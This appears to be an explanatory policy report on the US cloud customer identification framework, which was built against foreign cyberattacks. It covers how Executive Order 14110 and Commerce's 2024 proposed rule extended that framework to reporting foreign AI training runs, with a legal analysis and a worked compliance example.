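# Using cloud customer identification rules written against cyberattacks to oversee AI training

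## What was the cloud customer identification framework built to do?

The US cloud customer identification framework would require American companies that rent out computers over the internet to identify their foreign customers and keep records of them. President Trump ordered it on 19 January 2021, the last full day of his first term, in Executive Order 13984, *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency ...* (White House, 2021). The order was meant to help investigators trace hackers abroad who attack American targets from rented American servers. In October 2023 President Biden added a requirement to report foreign customers who train large AI models, and in January 2024 the Department of Commerce (2024) proposed a rule, under the same title as the 2021 order, to carry out both requirements. The AI requirement adopted the definitions and legal basis of the hacking rules.

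### Rented computers and known customers

Infrastructure as a service (IaaS) means renting processing, storage or networks on which the customer runs software of its choice, including the operating system. The provider owns and maintains the machines. NIST, the US standards agency, distinguishes this from platform as a service, where the customer supplies an application but the provider controls the operating system. IaaS customers have more freedom, and can use the same server to host a shop's website, run a university's climate model or control a network of infected computers.

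The 2021 order defines IaaS broadly. The definition covers free trials, virtual private servers (slices of one physical machine that behave like separate computers) and whole machines rented to a single customer. Commerce said in 2024 that it wanted a broad definition because attackers can use so many kinds of service. It counted content delivery networks, proxy services and domain name resolution as IaaS, but not domain name registration, because a registrar supplies no computing resource. Lawyers at the firm Wiley feared in *A Final Trump EO Would Regulate Cloud, Software and Remote Computing Services* that the wording might also cover cloud email and some social media. That reading is hard to reconcile with the requirement that customers be able to run their own software, but domain name resolution hardly meets that requirement either, and Commerce included it.

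Know your customer (KYC) is a duty, taken from banking, to establish who a customer is before or while serving them. Under the 2024 proposal, cloud providers would collect, verify and keep customer identities through written procedures called Customer Identification Programs. The law firm Steptoe, in *Commerce Proposes Significant New Regulations on AI Training and IaaS Providers*, likened these programs to those that some US financial institutions must run to combat money laundering.

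The banking model may not transfer well to cloud services. The National Security Telecommunications Advisory Committee (NSTAC), a panel of industry executives that advises the president, examined the question in a draft report, *Addressing the Abuse of Domestic Infrastructure by Foreign Malicious Actors* (2023). Experts told the committee that customers sign up for cloud services and open bank accounts at very different speeds. Some financial sector representatives thought know-your-customer (KYC) rules were of limited use even in their own sector. The committee could not obtain any study comparing the two sectors, so the analogy on which the framework was based was untested at that point.

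### The emergency behind the rules

The framework's legal basis is the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), which Congress passed in 1977. *The International Emergency Economic Powers Act: Origins, Evolution, and Use* (Casey and Rennack, 2024) places it at the centre of the modern American sanctions system.

Before using the act, the president must declare a national emergency over an "unusual and extraordinary threat" that comes wholly or in substantial part from abroad. The president may then investigate, regulate or prohibit dealings in property in which a foreign country or a foreign national has an interest. The clause useful for the cloud rules lets the president require any person to keep a full record of such dealings and give it to the government before, during or after the transaction. Wilful violations carry up to twenty years in prison. The president may use these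 powers only against the threat in the declaration, and must make a new declaration to use them against a new threat.

How far the act's powers extend is unsettled. On 20 February 2026, the Supreme Court held that the words "regulate . . . importation" do not authorise the president to impose tariffs (Congressional Research Service, 2026). Unlike tariffs, however, record-keeping is mentioned in the act.

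President Obama declared the relevant emergency on 1 April 2015 in Executive Order 13694, *Blocking the Property of Certain Persons ...* (White House, 2015). The order authorised the Treasury to freeze the American property of people it found responsible for serious cyberattacks from abroad that harmed critical infrastructure, knocked out computer networks, or stole money, trade secrets or personal data for gain. The Treasury did not have to warn its targets, because they could move their funds instantly. Obama amended the order in December 2016, citing among other reasons the growing use of malicious cyber activity to undermine democratic processes (White House, 2017). The emergency is still in force. *Continuation of the National Emergency With Respect to Significant Malicious Cyber-Enabled Activities* (White House, 2026) extended it for another year on 24 March 2026 and listed Executive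 Order 13984 among the steps presidents had taken to address it.

A freeze works only if its target can be identified, but the 2015 order did not require companies to know who had rented the servers used in an attack. Executive Order 13984 addressed that gap, and its definitions follow from the emergency it relies on. It defines malicious cyber-enabled activity as activity not authorised by US law that seeks to compromise or impair the confidentiality, integrity or availability of computers, networks or the information on them. A foreign person is any person or entity other than a US citizen, a US permanent resident, an entity organised under US law or a person located in the United States. A French student in Boston therefore counts as a US person, as does an American living in Paris, while a company incorporated in France is foreign.

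### What the 2021 order set out to fix

According to the order, foreign attackers rent and use American infrastructure, then move to replacement servers and destroy the evidence before officials can obtain information through legal process. Foreign resellers, who open accounts with US providers to supply the service to others, make it easier for attackers to gain access and harder to detect them.

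The main difficulty is speed. NSTAC described attackers setting up new infrastructure within hours or minutes, dismantling it after use and starting again with another provider. Some sign up as ordinary customers, while others pay with stolen cards or break into a legitimate customer's account. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Trust & Safety in Cloud Services* adds that American servers attract attackers because foreign traffic passing through them looks domestic and because a criminal market supplies stolen logins, often for dormant accounts. When a customer buys through a reseller, the provider may hold only the reseller's details. Commerce noted in 2024 that foreign resellers might not track customers' identities at all, which would leave no identity records to subpoena.

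Trump gave the Secretary of Commerce 180 days to propose regulations. The Department of Commerce (2021) instead began with an advance notice of proposed rulemaking in September 2021. It received twenty-one comments and learned that providers did not collect a uniform set of customer data, though they normally asked for an email address and a payment method.

Identity verification is the main tool. Under the order, providers would have to verify any foreign person who obtains an account and keep records that establish:

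- the person's name, address and national identification number;
- the means and source of payment, down to card numbers and virtual currency wallet addresses;
- an email address and telephone contact details;
- the internet protocol (IP) addresses from which the customer used or administered the account, with the date and time of each occasion.

Commerce later left the national identification number out of its proposal because it considered the requirement unduly burdensome. Access times matter because an IP address, the number that identifies a connection on the internet, can pass from one user to another within a day, so an address without a time may identify the wrong person. The order also let Commerce exempt providers, types of account or types of customer, for instance where a provider followed good security practices against abuse.

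Special measures, the coercive part of the framework, let Commerce bar cloud accounts or attach conditions to them in two situations, both of which require a finding about malicious cyber activity. In the first, Commerce has reasonable grounds to find that a foreign jurisdiction contains a significant number of people who offer US cloud services that attackers use, or who obtain such services for attacks themselves. In the second, a particular foreign person has shown a pattern of doing either. Commerce would first have to weigh the cost to American providers, the harm to legitimate business and the effect on national security and investigations. Steptoe compared these powers to section 311 of the USA PATRIOT Act, under which the Treasury can cut off foreign banks and whole jurisdictions that it considers a primary money-laundering concern.

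The order's provisions on information sharing were much less demanding. The Attorney General and the Secretary of Homeland Security were to consult the industry and, within 240 days, submit a report recommending ways to encourage voluntary sharing among providers and between providers and the government. The report was also to consider whether companies needed more protection from liability before they would share information.

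### Tracing an attack

An example adapted from a scenario in the NSTAC draft shows how the records would help. An employee of an American company opens an email attachment, and malware begins sending files out. The company's internet provider logged that the employee's computer sent about a gigabyte of data to a particular IP address at 11:22 one morning. Public registers show that the address belongs to an American hosting provider. Investigators serve legal process on the hosting provider, which looks up the account that held the address at 11:22. The account record includes a name, a payment card, a telephone number and the places the customer logged in from. It may also show other servers the customer rents, some of which may be in use against other victims.

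In 2021, a cloud provider's record of a customer might have contained a throwaway email address and a stolen card number. The framework was meant to replace these with a verified identity.

The process begins with an attack that has already harmed someone or is still doing so. Investigators use the address and time of the attack to work out which of a provider's accounts to ask about. Because the customer is hiding, the provider cannot simply rely on what the customer volunteers. The duty to verify has no minimum spend or quantity of computation, because a command server needs very little computing power and a free trial may be enough to run one. Once investigators have the account, they still need to learn who is behind it, but they already know roughly what the server did because they found it by tracing the damage.

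NSTAC doubted that verification would achieve much even for this purpose. Its draft concludes that the requirement would be unlikely to reduce abuse by foreign actors, and that nobody has a quick and accurate way to tell foreign customers from domestic ones in routine online sign-ups. Rules aimed only at foreigners would give attackers another reason to pose as Americans. The committee's members come from the industry that would bear the cost, so their conclusions call for some caution. But the government's side had little evidence to counter their view, and at least one official conceded having no data on whether the requirement would be useful.

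These objections weaken the case for deterrence more than the case for investigation. A capable intelligence service can buy or steal an identity that passes a check at sign-up, but it still leaves payment and login records that investigators can compare with other accounts after an attack. The committee similarly found that attribution is more attainable once an event has occurred, though slow, costly and laborious. This evidence suggests the framework was more useful for reconstructing attacks than for stopping them.

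### Training runs and operations

Training an AI model is a different use of the same rented machines. A model is essentially a very large set of adjustable numbers called parameters. Commerce's 2024 definition of a training run is any process by which a model learns from data using computing power. Typically, a program feeds the model small batches of text or other data, measures how far the output is from the target, and adjusts the parameters to reduce the error. The largest runs repeat this for weeks or months.

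Nearly all of that work is multiplication and addition. Each arithmetic step, on integers or on floating-point numbers (a computer's version of decimals), counts as one operation. For the usual kind of language model, a common rule of thumb is six operations for every parameter and every token, a token being a word or a piece of one: two to produce the output and four to work out the corrections. The total is then

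operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens.

Training a model with 70 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes about 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations. Someone who knows only the hardware can estimate the number of operations by multiplying the number of chips, the top speed of each, the share of that speed they reach, and the running time. For example, a thousand chips, each with a top speed of 10¹⁵ operations per second, perform roughly 10²⁴ operations if they run at 40 per cent of that speed for thirty days.

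Regulators care about a model's abilities but cannot observe them until the model has been built and tested, so they count the operations used to train it. A developer can plan and price this computation in advance, and others can estimate it during training. Models trained with more computation, on more data, have also tended to be more capable. The relation is loose, since better algorithms and better data let later developers reach the same ability with fewer operations, and the count does not show what anyone intends to do with the model. Commerce nonetheless wrote in 2024 that the technical conditions for making a model reportable might include a specified quantity of computation in pre-training, the first and usually the largest stage of training.

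## How and why did Executive Order 14110 add AI training to it?

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, the White House's *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), on 30 October 2023. Section 4.2 contains two separate duties to report AI training. AI developers and the owners of large computing clusters report on themselves under subsections (a) and (b), and cloud providers report on their foreign customers under subsections (c) to (e). The duties rest on different statutes, and only the cloud providers' duty belongs to the framework that began with the 2021 hacking order.

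### Two reporting duties

The developers' duty relies on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that gives the president powers over industry for national defence. Biden told the Commerce Department to require reports from companies that were developing a "dual-use foundation model" or had shown an intent to. The order defines this as a general-purpose model with at least tens of billions of parameters that performs very well, or could easily be modified to do so, at tasks that seriously threaten security, the economy or public health. It gives three examples: helping non-experts make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, automating powerful cyberattacks, and evading human control through deception.

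A developer would have to describe its training plans and the security around them. It would also have to report who owned and held the model's weights (the parameters that training produces) and the results of red-team tests, in which testers look for dangerous or unwanted behaviour. Anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a potential large-scale computing cluster would have to report its location and computing power.

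Cloud providers would report much less. They would have to file a report when a foreign person used their service to train a large AI model with "potential capabilities" that might help someone carry out a cyberattack. At a minimum, they would have to identify the customer and disclose that the training run existed, though Commerce could ask for more.

| | Developers and cluster owners, 4.2(a)–(b) | Cloud providers, 4.2(c)–(e) |
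|---|---|---|
| Who reports | Companies building or intending to build dual-use foundation models; holders of large clusters | US cloud providers, with foreign resellers reporting through them |
| About whom | Themselves | Foreign customers |
| Legal basis | Defense Production Act | IEEPA, under the 2015 cyber emergency |
| Deadline for Commerce | Require reports within 90 days | Propose training-report rules within 90 days and reseller identity rules within 180 days |
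| Interim trigger | More than 10²⁶ operations, or 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequence data; separately, a cluster capable of 10²⁰ operations per second | More than 10²⁶ operations on a cluster capable of 10²⁰ operations per second |

The order gave Commerce 90 days, until 28 January 2024, to require reports from developers, using the interim thresholds until it wrote its own. By the same deadline, Commerce had only to propose regulations for cloud providers, and the order set no date for making them final. Commerce released its proposal, which was not binding, on 26 January.

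The cloud providers' duty fills a gap in the developers' duty. Subsection (a) does not limit the developers' duty to American companies, but a laboratory in Shenzhen that rented American servers would have had little reason to answer questions from the Commerce Department. A report on the cluster would cover the machines but not identify who was renting them. The cloud provider, however, deals with the tenant and is subject to American law.

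### How the text connects training to cyberattacks

Subsection (c) opens with President Biden's finding that "additional steps must be taken" to deal with the cyber emergency declared in 2015. Trump used the same wording in 2021. According to Biden's finding, the steps are meant to address the use of American cloud services by foreign malicious cyber actors, impose more record-keeping on foreign transactions, and help investigate transactions involving those actors. The finding does not mention AI, which first comes up in the instructions to Commerce that follow.

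The 2023 order takes its definitions of "foreign person", "Infrastructure as a Service Product" and the related terms for providers and accounts from section 5 of the 2021 order. It does not define malicious cyber-enabled activity, so the 2021 definition, which requires unauthorised activity against computers, networks or data, is the natural one to use. Ordinary training does not meet that definition, because a customer who trains a model on servers they pay for has not broken into anything.

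The drafters used conditional wording to connect AI training to cyberattacks. A reportable model need only have "potential capabilities" that "could be used" in an attack. The definition of a dual-use foundation model is stricter. It requires "high levels of performance" at dangerous tasks, or that the model could easily be modified to reach them.

The choice of emergency also seems to have narrowed the dangers the cloud duty could address, since an emergency about cyberattacks offers no obvious basis for collecting reports on models that might help design a pathogen. The order mentions chemical, biological and nuclear weapons when it defines the models developers must report, but not when it describes the models cloud providers must report. The interim triggers differ in the same way. A developer that used 10²⁴ operations to train a model mainly on biological sequence data would have to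 report itself, but a cloud provider would not have to report a foreign customer for the same training run.

The rules for foreign resellers are the closest link between the two orders. Under subsection (c), an American provider would have to stop a foreign reseller from supplying its service unless the reseller reported each time a foreign customer trained a reportable model. The provider would then pass the report to Commerce.

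Subsection (d), which does not mention AI, goes further. It would require American providers to ensure that their foreign resellers verify the identity of every foreign person who opens an account, whatever the customer does with it. The list of records to keep follows the 2021 list almost word for word but omits the national identification number. The 2021 order had stated that resellers made it easier for attackers to avoid detection, and Biden used an order on AI to extend identity checks to the resellers' customers.

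Subsection (e) lets the Secretary of Commerce use all the president's powers under IEEPA to carry out subsections (c) and (d). A president who uses the act must immediately send Congress a report explaining the threat, why the measures are necessary and which foreign countries they concern. Biden wrote to the Speaker of the House on the day he signed the order, and his letter discusses only subsections (c) to (e). This confirms that the developers' duty had a separate legal basis.

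The short letter justifies the new requirements by citing the continuing emergency and "developments in associated technologies". That phrase is its only explanation for extending a programme against hackers to the training of AI models. It names no country and describes no attack involving such a model.

### Why use the existing framework?

Neither the order nor the letter explains why the administration chose this route, but its advantages are fairly clear. The cyber emergency was already in force, so Biden did not have to declare a new one or argue that foreign AI training was itself an "unusual and extraordinary threat". IEEPA also allows the president to demand information while a transaction is still under way, which is useful when a training run can last for months.

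Commerce had also begun work on regulating cloud accounts. Trump had ordered it to do so, and it had consulted the industry in 2021. The Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of Commerce responsible for the proposal, said that the 2024 text incorporated many of the comments from that consultation, and the proposal kept the 2021 docket number. Officials had 90 days to produce a proposal on AI training, and they could add a section to a rule they already had to write, without waiting for Congress to pass a statute.

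Although IEEPA was convenient, it covers only dealings with a foreign interest, so it offered no straightforward way to make providers report American customers. The administration also had to present the training reports as a response to cyberattacks, even if it had other reasons for wanting them.

### What officials said the reports were for

Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo described a broader purpose in an interview on 26 January 2024, the day the department released the proposal. She said the United States could not have "non-state actors or China or folks who we don't want" using American clouds to train their models (Taipei Times, 2024). She added that the government already restricted exports of chips and that the same chips were in American data centres, so it had to think about "closing down that avenue for potential malicious activity".

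Raimondo also spoke more broadly about which customers the government wanted reported. At an event the same day, she said Commerce was starting to require cloud companies to report every time a non-US entity used their services to train a large language model, according to Caixin Global's *U.S. Wants Cloud Firms to Report Foreign Users Building AI* (2024). In other remarks, quoted in Marianas Variety's *Eying China, US proposes ‘know your customer’ cloud computing requirements*, she said providers should bear the burden of knowing which of their biggest customers were "training the biggest models".

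The concern about chips was that a Chinese company that could not buy the most advanced American chips could rent time on them from Amazon, Microsoft or Google. The South China Morning Post reported that Commerce was also looking at ways to regulate cloud services through export controls. Fortune (2024) reported that Washington could use the proposed requirements to cut off a major way for Chinese firms to access the data centres they needed for AI.

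This rationale differs from the one in the order. The cloud provisions, subsections (c) to (e), do not mention China or any other foreign country, and they require training reports only for models with some connection to cyberattacks, however loose. They also require information, whereas Raimondo spoke of closing off access. If a Chinese company trained a customer-service chatbot on rented American chips and never attacked anyone, a cybercrime investigator would have little use for a report about it, but an official trying to keep advanced computing power from Chinese AI companies would want to know immediately.

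Raimondo's reference to "malicious activity" tied her remarks partly to the order, and the two purposes can overlap. For example, a foreign government that trained a model to find software vulnerabilities might well give it to its hackers. Still, her remarks are good evidence that the department saw the reports partly as a supplement to chip controls. The Bureau of Industry and Security, which wrote the rule, also administers those controls.

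CSET (2024), a research centre at Georgetown University, treated the rule as having two objectives and recommended that Commerce start with customer identification, which it considered an appropriate first step towards both. Trade associations wanted to separate the two objectives. CTA (2024), which represents consumer technology companies, thought the training reports were so new that they needed further work with experts before Commerce proposed any rule.

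BSA (2024), a software industry association whose members include Microsoft, IBM and Oracle, asked for two separate regulatory processes. It argued that the 2021 order addressed misuse of cloud services, while the 2023 order concerned their legitimate use to train AI models. This slightly overstates what the 2023 order says, because BSA took the order's purpose from its general policy statement, but the finding in subsection (c) is about malicious actors. It does accurately describe what providers would report, since nearly all the training covered would be lawful. BSA did not object to the basic idea, and said that know-your-customer rules could be important if they focused on the most capable models.

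### Can a cyber emergency support reports on lawful training?

The president may use IEEPA only against the threat named in an emergency declaration. Biden did not declare a new emergency over AI, so the legality of requiring cloud providers to report AI training depends on whether those reports help deal with cyberattacks from abroad.

There is a reasonable case that the emergency over cyberattacks also covers reports on AI training. A model that can find and exploit software vulnerabilities is useful to attackers, and the government would rather learn of it before an attack than afterwards. A record of what a customer did can be useful even if the customer broke no law. The identity checks in the 2021 order would also fall mostly on innocent people, since a provider cannot know at sign-up which customers are hackers. If the emergency allows the government to require records on all foreign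 customers in order to find a few attackers, it arguably also allows the government to require reports on a much smaller group with unusually powerful models.

The opposing argument is that the connection is too weak. The Center for Democracy & Technology said in *CDT Comments on Commerce Dept. KYC NPRM* (2024) that it was unclear which large model would *not* have potential capabilities that could be used in an attack. Models that help people write code were already widely available, and attackers were already using them. If the description fits every large model, the reference to cyber activity doesn't narrow the rule, and the government is collecting reports on AI development in general. Raimondo's remarks would help a challenger argue this, because competition with China in AI looks like another purpose. The government could reply that a court should judge the rule by its text and not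 by an interview.

A foreign customer might also invoke one of the act's exceptions, which bars the president from using the act to regulate or prohibit, even indirectly, the import or export of "information or informational materials" in any format. The customer might argue that a trained model is a file of information that it wants to export. This argument would be stronger against a ban than against a reporting requirement, which leaves the customer free to train the model and export it.

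The government's position would therefore be stronger if Commerce defined a reportable model by evidence of hacking ability, which is clearly connected to the emergency. A definition based only on size would have a weaker connection, since it would rely on the assumption that large models are generally good at hacking.

#### The tariff ruling

In *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* (2026), the Supreme Court voted six to three to reject the government's view that the act's power to regulate imports includes a power to impose tariffs. The majority reasoned that each of the nine verbs in the relevant clause, such as "investigate", "regulate" and "prohibit", authorises a separate kind of step, either a sanction on foreigners or a control on "domestic actors engaged in foreign commerce". None of the verbs refers to raising revenue, and no earlier president had used the act to impose tariffs.

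This reasoning mostly supports a reporting duty. An American cloud provider with foreign customers is a domestic actor engaged in foreign commerce. The act explicitly grants the power to demand reports, so the government would not have to infer it from a general word such as "regulate". The Court expressly declined to set the outer limits of the power to regulate imports. It also did not decide how closely a measure must relate to the declared emergency, which is the main difficulty with the training reports.

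Chief Justice Roberts also relied on the major questions doctrine, under which the executive needs clear authorisation from Congress for powers of vast economic or political significance. He rejected an exception for emergency laws. The Congressional Research Service explains that this part of his opinion is not binding because only two other justices joined it. The doctrine would probably matter little for a duty to file reports, because the act mentions such a duty and it would cost far less than the programmes in the earlier cases. The doctrine could matter more if a president used the act to make foreign customers obtain permission before training a model.

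The Congressional Research Service discusses the ruling's consequences for tariffs. These inferences about reporting duties follow from the Court's reasoning, but the Court did not adopt them in its decision.

#### The Stored Communications Act

Lawyers who examined the reporting duty in 2024 worried more about the Stored Communications Act, which protects customer records held by companies that offer computer storage or processing to the public. The government generally needs a subpoena, court order or warrant to compel a company to disclose these records. The Center for Democracy & Technology argued that most cloud providers fall under the act, and that the proposed rule would make them send Commerce customers' names, addresses and payment details without any of these. Records of the IP addresses a customer used might require a court order. The Center cited a *Lawfare* article by Robert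 Litt, a former general counsel to the Director of National Intelligence, and Richard Salgado, a former Justice Department official who later worked at Google. BSA also warned of a conflict with the act.

The objection shows how much the AI addition changed the framework. The centre had privacy concerns about the original identity checks but did not think they breached the Stored Communications Act. Those checks leave the records with the provider until investigators have a reason to obtain them through legal process, whereas the training duty requires the provider to send customer information to the government even when there is no investigation.

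The government could point to IEEPA's broad language, which lets the president require reports from "any person". IEEPA also protects companies from liability for what they do in good faith to comply. That protection would reassure a provider worried about customer lawsuits, but it does not settle whether Commerce may order the disclosure. The centre argued that IEEPA's general provisions cannot override a detailed and specific law on customer records. Congress also passed that law, the Stored Communications Act, in 1986, nine years after IEEPA, which makes it harder to argue that IEEPA implicitly overrides it. The Act's emergency exception is of little help to the government, because it requires a danger of death or serious injury, which a declaration of economic emergency does not establish.

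Judging by the arguments made in 2024, this was a more immediate legal problem than how far the cyber emergency extended. Defining reportable models more narrowly would strengthen the link to cyberattacks, but providers would still be handing over protected records without a subpoena. The centre asked Commerce to drop the compelled reports or limit them to companies not covered by the Stored Communications Act. BSA suggested requiring customers to report instead, which would avoid making providers disclose customer records but would depend on foreign developers reporting their own training.

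## What would a cloud provider have had to report?

One section of Commerce's 2024 proposed rule, 15 CFR 7.308, covers reports on AI training. It would require an American cloud provider to report to Commerce whenever it had "knowledge" of a "covered transaction". In January 2025, Trump revoked the 2023 order that the section was based on (presidential notice, Federal Register, 2025).

### Which deals count

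A transaction is covered if it is by, for or on behalf of a foreign person and "results or could result" in the training of a reportable model. Commerce would set the technical conditions for a reportable model in separate interpretive rules. Commerce defined a transaction as any transfer of value, "whether proposed or completed", including a purchase of services, an investment or a merger. A foreign customer's request for a price on a large cluster might therefore count as a covered transaction.

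The words "could result" are also very broad. They could cover any foreign company that rents enough chips for long enough to train a reportable model, even if it plans to use them for weather simulation. The US-China Business Council cited this test when it complained of a mismatch between what Commerce expected and what companies could feasibly do. The law firm Wilson Sonsini warned that if Commerce also defined the models broadly, it might receive reports on nearly every foreign party training one. According to Akin's *Industry Files Comments to Proposed Rule on Malicious Cyber-Enabled Activities*, Commerce received 522 submissions on the proposal. Some offered narrower or different definitions of a large AI model.

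### Commerce's four examples

Commerce gave four examples of covered transactions, all of which depend on facts that an ordinary identity check would not reveal.

The simplest case is a direct contract in which a foreign company agrees with an American cloud provider to train a model on the provider's servers, and the model's specifications meet Commerce's technical conditions. The customer has been open about its plans, but the compliance officer still needs the specifications. These do not appear on a passport or a certificate of incorporation, so even a careful identity check would not show the provider that the deal was reportable.

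Cloud companies sometimes invest in AI start-ups and pay partly in credits for computing time. In Commerce's example, an American company invests in a foreign one on these terms and has reason to believe that the foreign company intends to use the credits to train a reportable model. The deal is covered before any training starts. Evidence of that intent would probably be in the investment team's files, which the staff who open cloud accounts may never see.

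A deal can also become reportable after training has begun. Suppose an American company agrees to train a model for a foreign client, and the agreed specifications fall short of the technical conditions. If the company then changes the procedure or learns something new about the model's abilities, it may have reason to believe that the model will meet the conditions. The company would therefore have to keep reviewing the work during training. The periodic reviews in Customer Identification Programs would not be enough, because they check whether the customer's details are still accurate.

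In Commerce's remaining example, an American company trains a reportable model for a foreign client on equipment housed in another company's data centre. The company doing the training has to report it, and Commerce does not give the data centre's owner that responsibility.

It is hard to see how a company that trains models for clients counts as a cloud provider, because IaaS customers run software they choose, whereas these clients receive a finished model. Section 7.308 puts the reporting duty on cloud providers, yet the examples about the growing model and the shared building describe the company only as a "U.S. person". The proposed text leaves open whether Commerce wanted to include firms that build models to order or assumed that such firms also rent out computers.

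### Knowledge and deadlines

Commerce based its definition of knowledge on the one in export control rules. It covers being aware that something is highly probable as well as actually knowing it, and officials may infer that awareness if a person consciously disregards known facts or wilfully avoids learning facts. A salesperson could not protect the provider by asking a customer not to mention what the chips were for.

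The phrase "could result" makes this test easier for the government to meet. If the provider only has to know that a deal *could* lead to a reportable model, it might be enough that the provider knows the size of the cluster. The examples support a narrower reading, because each involves a particular model that the foreign company plans to train or has commissioned.

Commerce's explanation of the penalties adds to the uncertainty by describing a violation as failing to report a covered transaction that a provider "knows or should know" about. "Should know" usually includes carelessness, so it could cover a provider that never thought to ask, even if nothing had suggested that it should. The regulation's definition of knowledge is narrower. A court would normally give more weight to the text of a regulation than to the explanation published with it, but a cautious compliance officer would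 plan for the stricter standard.

The provider would have 15 calendar days to file a report, counted from the transaction "or" from when the provider or reseller gained knowledge of it. Commerce did not explain which date governs when the two differ. If the period began with the transaction, a provider that learned of the training a month after signing would already be late. Counting from knowledge makes more sense, since the provider has no duty to report until then.

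Commerce could then ask for more information about "activities or risks that present concerns to U.S. national security", a much wider subject than cyberattacks. The provider would have 15 days to reply. It would also have 15 days to correct a report after learning that it had been inaccurate when filed.

### What the report contains

The first part of the report identifies the customer. In 2021 Trump had told Commerce which customer records its proposed identity rules should cover, and Commerce copied this part almost field for field from that list. The copied fields are name and address, payment details, email and telephone, and the IP address and time of each login. Commerce dropped the national identification number and added any other names a business trades under, the country under whose laws a company is organised, the place the training request came from, and the customer's beneficial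 owners (people who control the customer or own at least 25 per cent of it). The entry on IP addresses keeps the original explanation that they relate to "ongoing verification" of who owns the account.

That entry is much less useful in a training report, because a lawful training run involves no attack for investigators to link to the account. A report filed within 15 days of signature might also come before the customer had logged in to train anything. The addresses could still help if, for example, staff in one country were secretly running an account for a company registered in another.

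The second part of the report describes the training:

- an estimate of the number of operations;
- the expected start and completion dates;
- the training practices, including the main model of accelerator, the specialised chip that does most of the arithmetic;
- the policies and procedures for storing trained model weights securely and controlling access to them;
- any cybersecurity or insider incident in the past four years that led to unauthorised access to model weights or source code, or to other serious damage.

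None of these items comes from the 2021 order. They are closer to what Biden wanted AI developers to report about themselves, but without the safety test results. The list also omits the model's purpose and hacking ability, although the stated reason for reporting a model was that it might be used in cyberattacks. CSET's *Comment on BIS Request for Comment* asked Commerce to explain its "AI monitoring" objective more clearly, and the list does not make that objective clearer.

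Commerce also did not make clear whether it was asking about the provider's security or the customer's. The weights might be stored on the provider's servers, while the customer decides which of its employees can copy them. In CCIA's *IaaS Multi Association Letter* (2024), trade associations assumed that Commerce meant the customer's practices and objected that providers do not readily have that information.

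A company could easily have underestimated how much it would have to report, because the questions about operations, chips and security appear only in the text of the proposed regulation. In the explanation that precedes that text, Commerce mentions only the identity details and the existence of the training run, and asks what else it should require. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine repeated this shorter list in its note on the proposal.

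Commerce could exempt providers with an approved anti-abuse programme from the identity checks, but not from the reporting requirement in section 7.308. An exempt provider would therefore have to report identity details that Commerce had excused it from collecting. Providers without an exemption would also have to describe, in their yearly certification to Commerce, the tools they used to detect reportable training runs.

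### Foreign resellers

Commerce has little direct power over a cloud reseller in Jakarta. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine noted that the proposal left American providers to enforce the identity checks against their foreign resellers. Providers would have to enforce the training reports in the same way.

A reseller would have 15 days to send its report to the provider, and the provider would have to file it with Commerce within 30 days of the transaction. If a customer signed with a reseller on 1 June, the reseller's report would be due on 16 June and the provider's on 1 July. These deadlines work only if the reseller knows about the training from the start. A reseller that learned of the training on 10 July would have until 25 July to report, but the provider's deadline would already have passed on 1 July. Commerce would have needed to fix this in a final rule.

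Before supplying a foreign reseller, the provider would have to make all reasonable efforts to ensure that the reseller complied. If evidence of a breach emerged, the provider would notify the reseller and ask for written proof that it had complied or fixed the problem. If further evidence showed that the reseller was still not complying, the provider would have to suspend service until the reseller gave adequate assurances that it would comply in future.

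Commerce set no deadline for the suspension. By contrast, if a reseller neglected its identity checks and did not fix the problem, the provider would have to end the relationship within 30 days. Suspension would still cut off everything the provider supplied to the reseller, so a shop that hosted its website through the reseller could go offline because another customer's training run went unreported.

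### From signature to filed report

Suppose Fjordtale, a fictional Norwegian company that makes translation software, wants to train a model with 300 billion parameters on 60 trillion tokens. At six operations per parameter per token, it needs about 1.1 × 10²⁶ operations. Suppose also that Commerce has adopted the interim trigger from Biden's order, which was more than 10²⁶ operations on a cluster capable of 10²⁰ operations per second.

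In February Fjordtale opens an account with Prairie Cloud, an American provider. Prairie verifies the company and its founder, who owns 40 per cent of it. On 3 March they sign a $120 million contract for the use of 60,000 chips for forty days from 1 May. Each chip has a top speed of 2 × 10¹⁵ operations per second, for a combined 1.2 × 10²⁰. Fjordtale's engineers have already sent Prairie the model's specifications to help it set up the network, so Prairie has knowledge of a covered transaction when it signs. Its report is due by 18 March.

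The compliance officer starts with the information Prairie already has.

| Item in the report | In Prairie's own records? | What only Fjordtale could supply |
|---|---|---|
| Names, address, owners, email and telephone | Yes, from the identity check | Nothing, unless the details have changed |
| Payment details | Yes, from billing records | Nothing |
| IP addresses and login times | Yes, from access logs | Nothing |
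| Origin of the training request | Probably, from correspondence and logs | Confirmation, if staff work in several countries |
| Main accelerator model | Yes, from the contract | Nothing |
| Start and completion dates | Only the rental dates | The planned dates of the run |
| Number of operations | Only a ceiling, from the hardware | The planned size of the model and its training data |
| Other training practices | No | Nearly everything |
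| Protection of model weights | Only Prairie's own safeguards | Fjordtale's policies and any copies held elsewhere |
| Security incidents in the past four years | Only incidents that Prairie knows about | The rest of Fjordtale's history |

Prairie can complete almost all of the identity section without contacting the customer. It can also calculate that the chips would perform about 4.1 × 10²⁶ operations if they ran at full speed for all forty days. Fjordtale plans to use only about a quarter of that, which Prairie knows because the engineers sent the specifications.

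On 6 March the officer sends Fjordtale a questionnaire about the remaining items. Fjordtale replies a week later with its security policy and discloses that a contractor copied source code from a previous model two years earlier. The officer cannot check whether there were other incidents, but has to certify that the report is "true, correct, and complete". Prairie files it on 17 March. A week later Commerce asks who will have access to the finished model, and Prairie has until 8 April to find out from Fjordtale and reply.

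In June, Prairie learns that Fjordtale had concealed a theft of model weights from the previous year. The March report was inaccurate when filed, so Prairie has 15 days to correct it.

Prairie's duty is less clear if the customer's plan changes. If Fjordtale decides in May to train on 80 trillion tokens, the run grows to about 1.4 × 10²⁶ operations. Prairie's original estimate was accurate when filed, so the duty to correct does not clearly apply. But another clause treats statements to Commerce as continuing in effect until the company notifies the department otherwise, so Prairie would be wise to send the new figure.

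### Penalties

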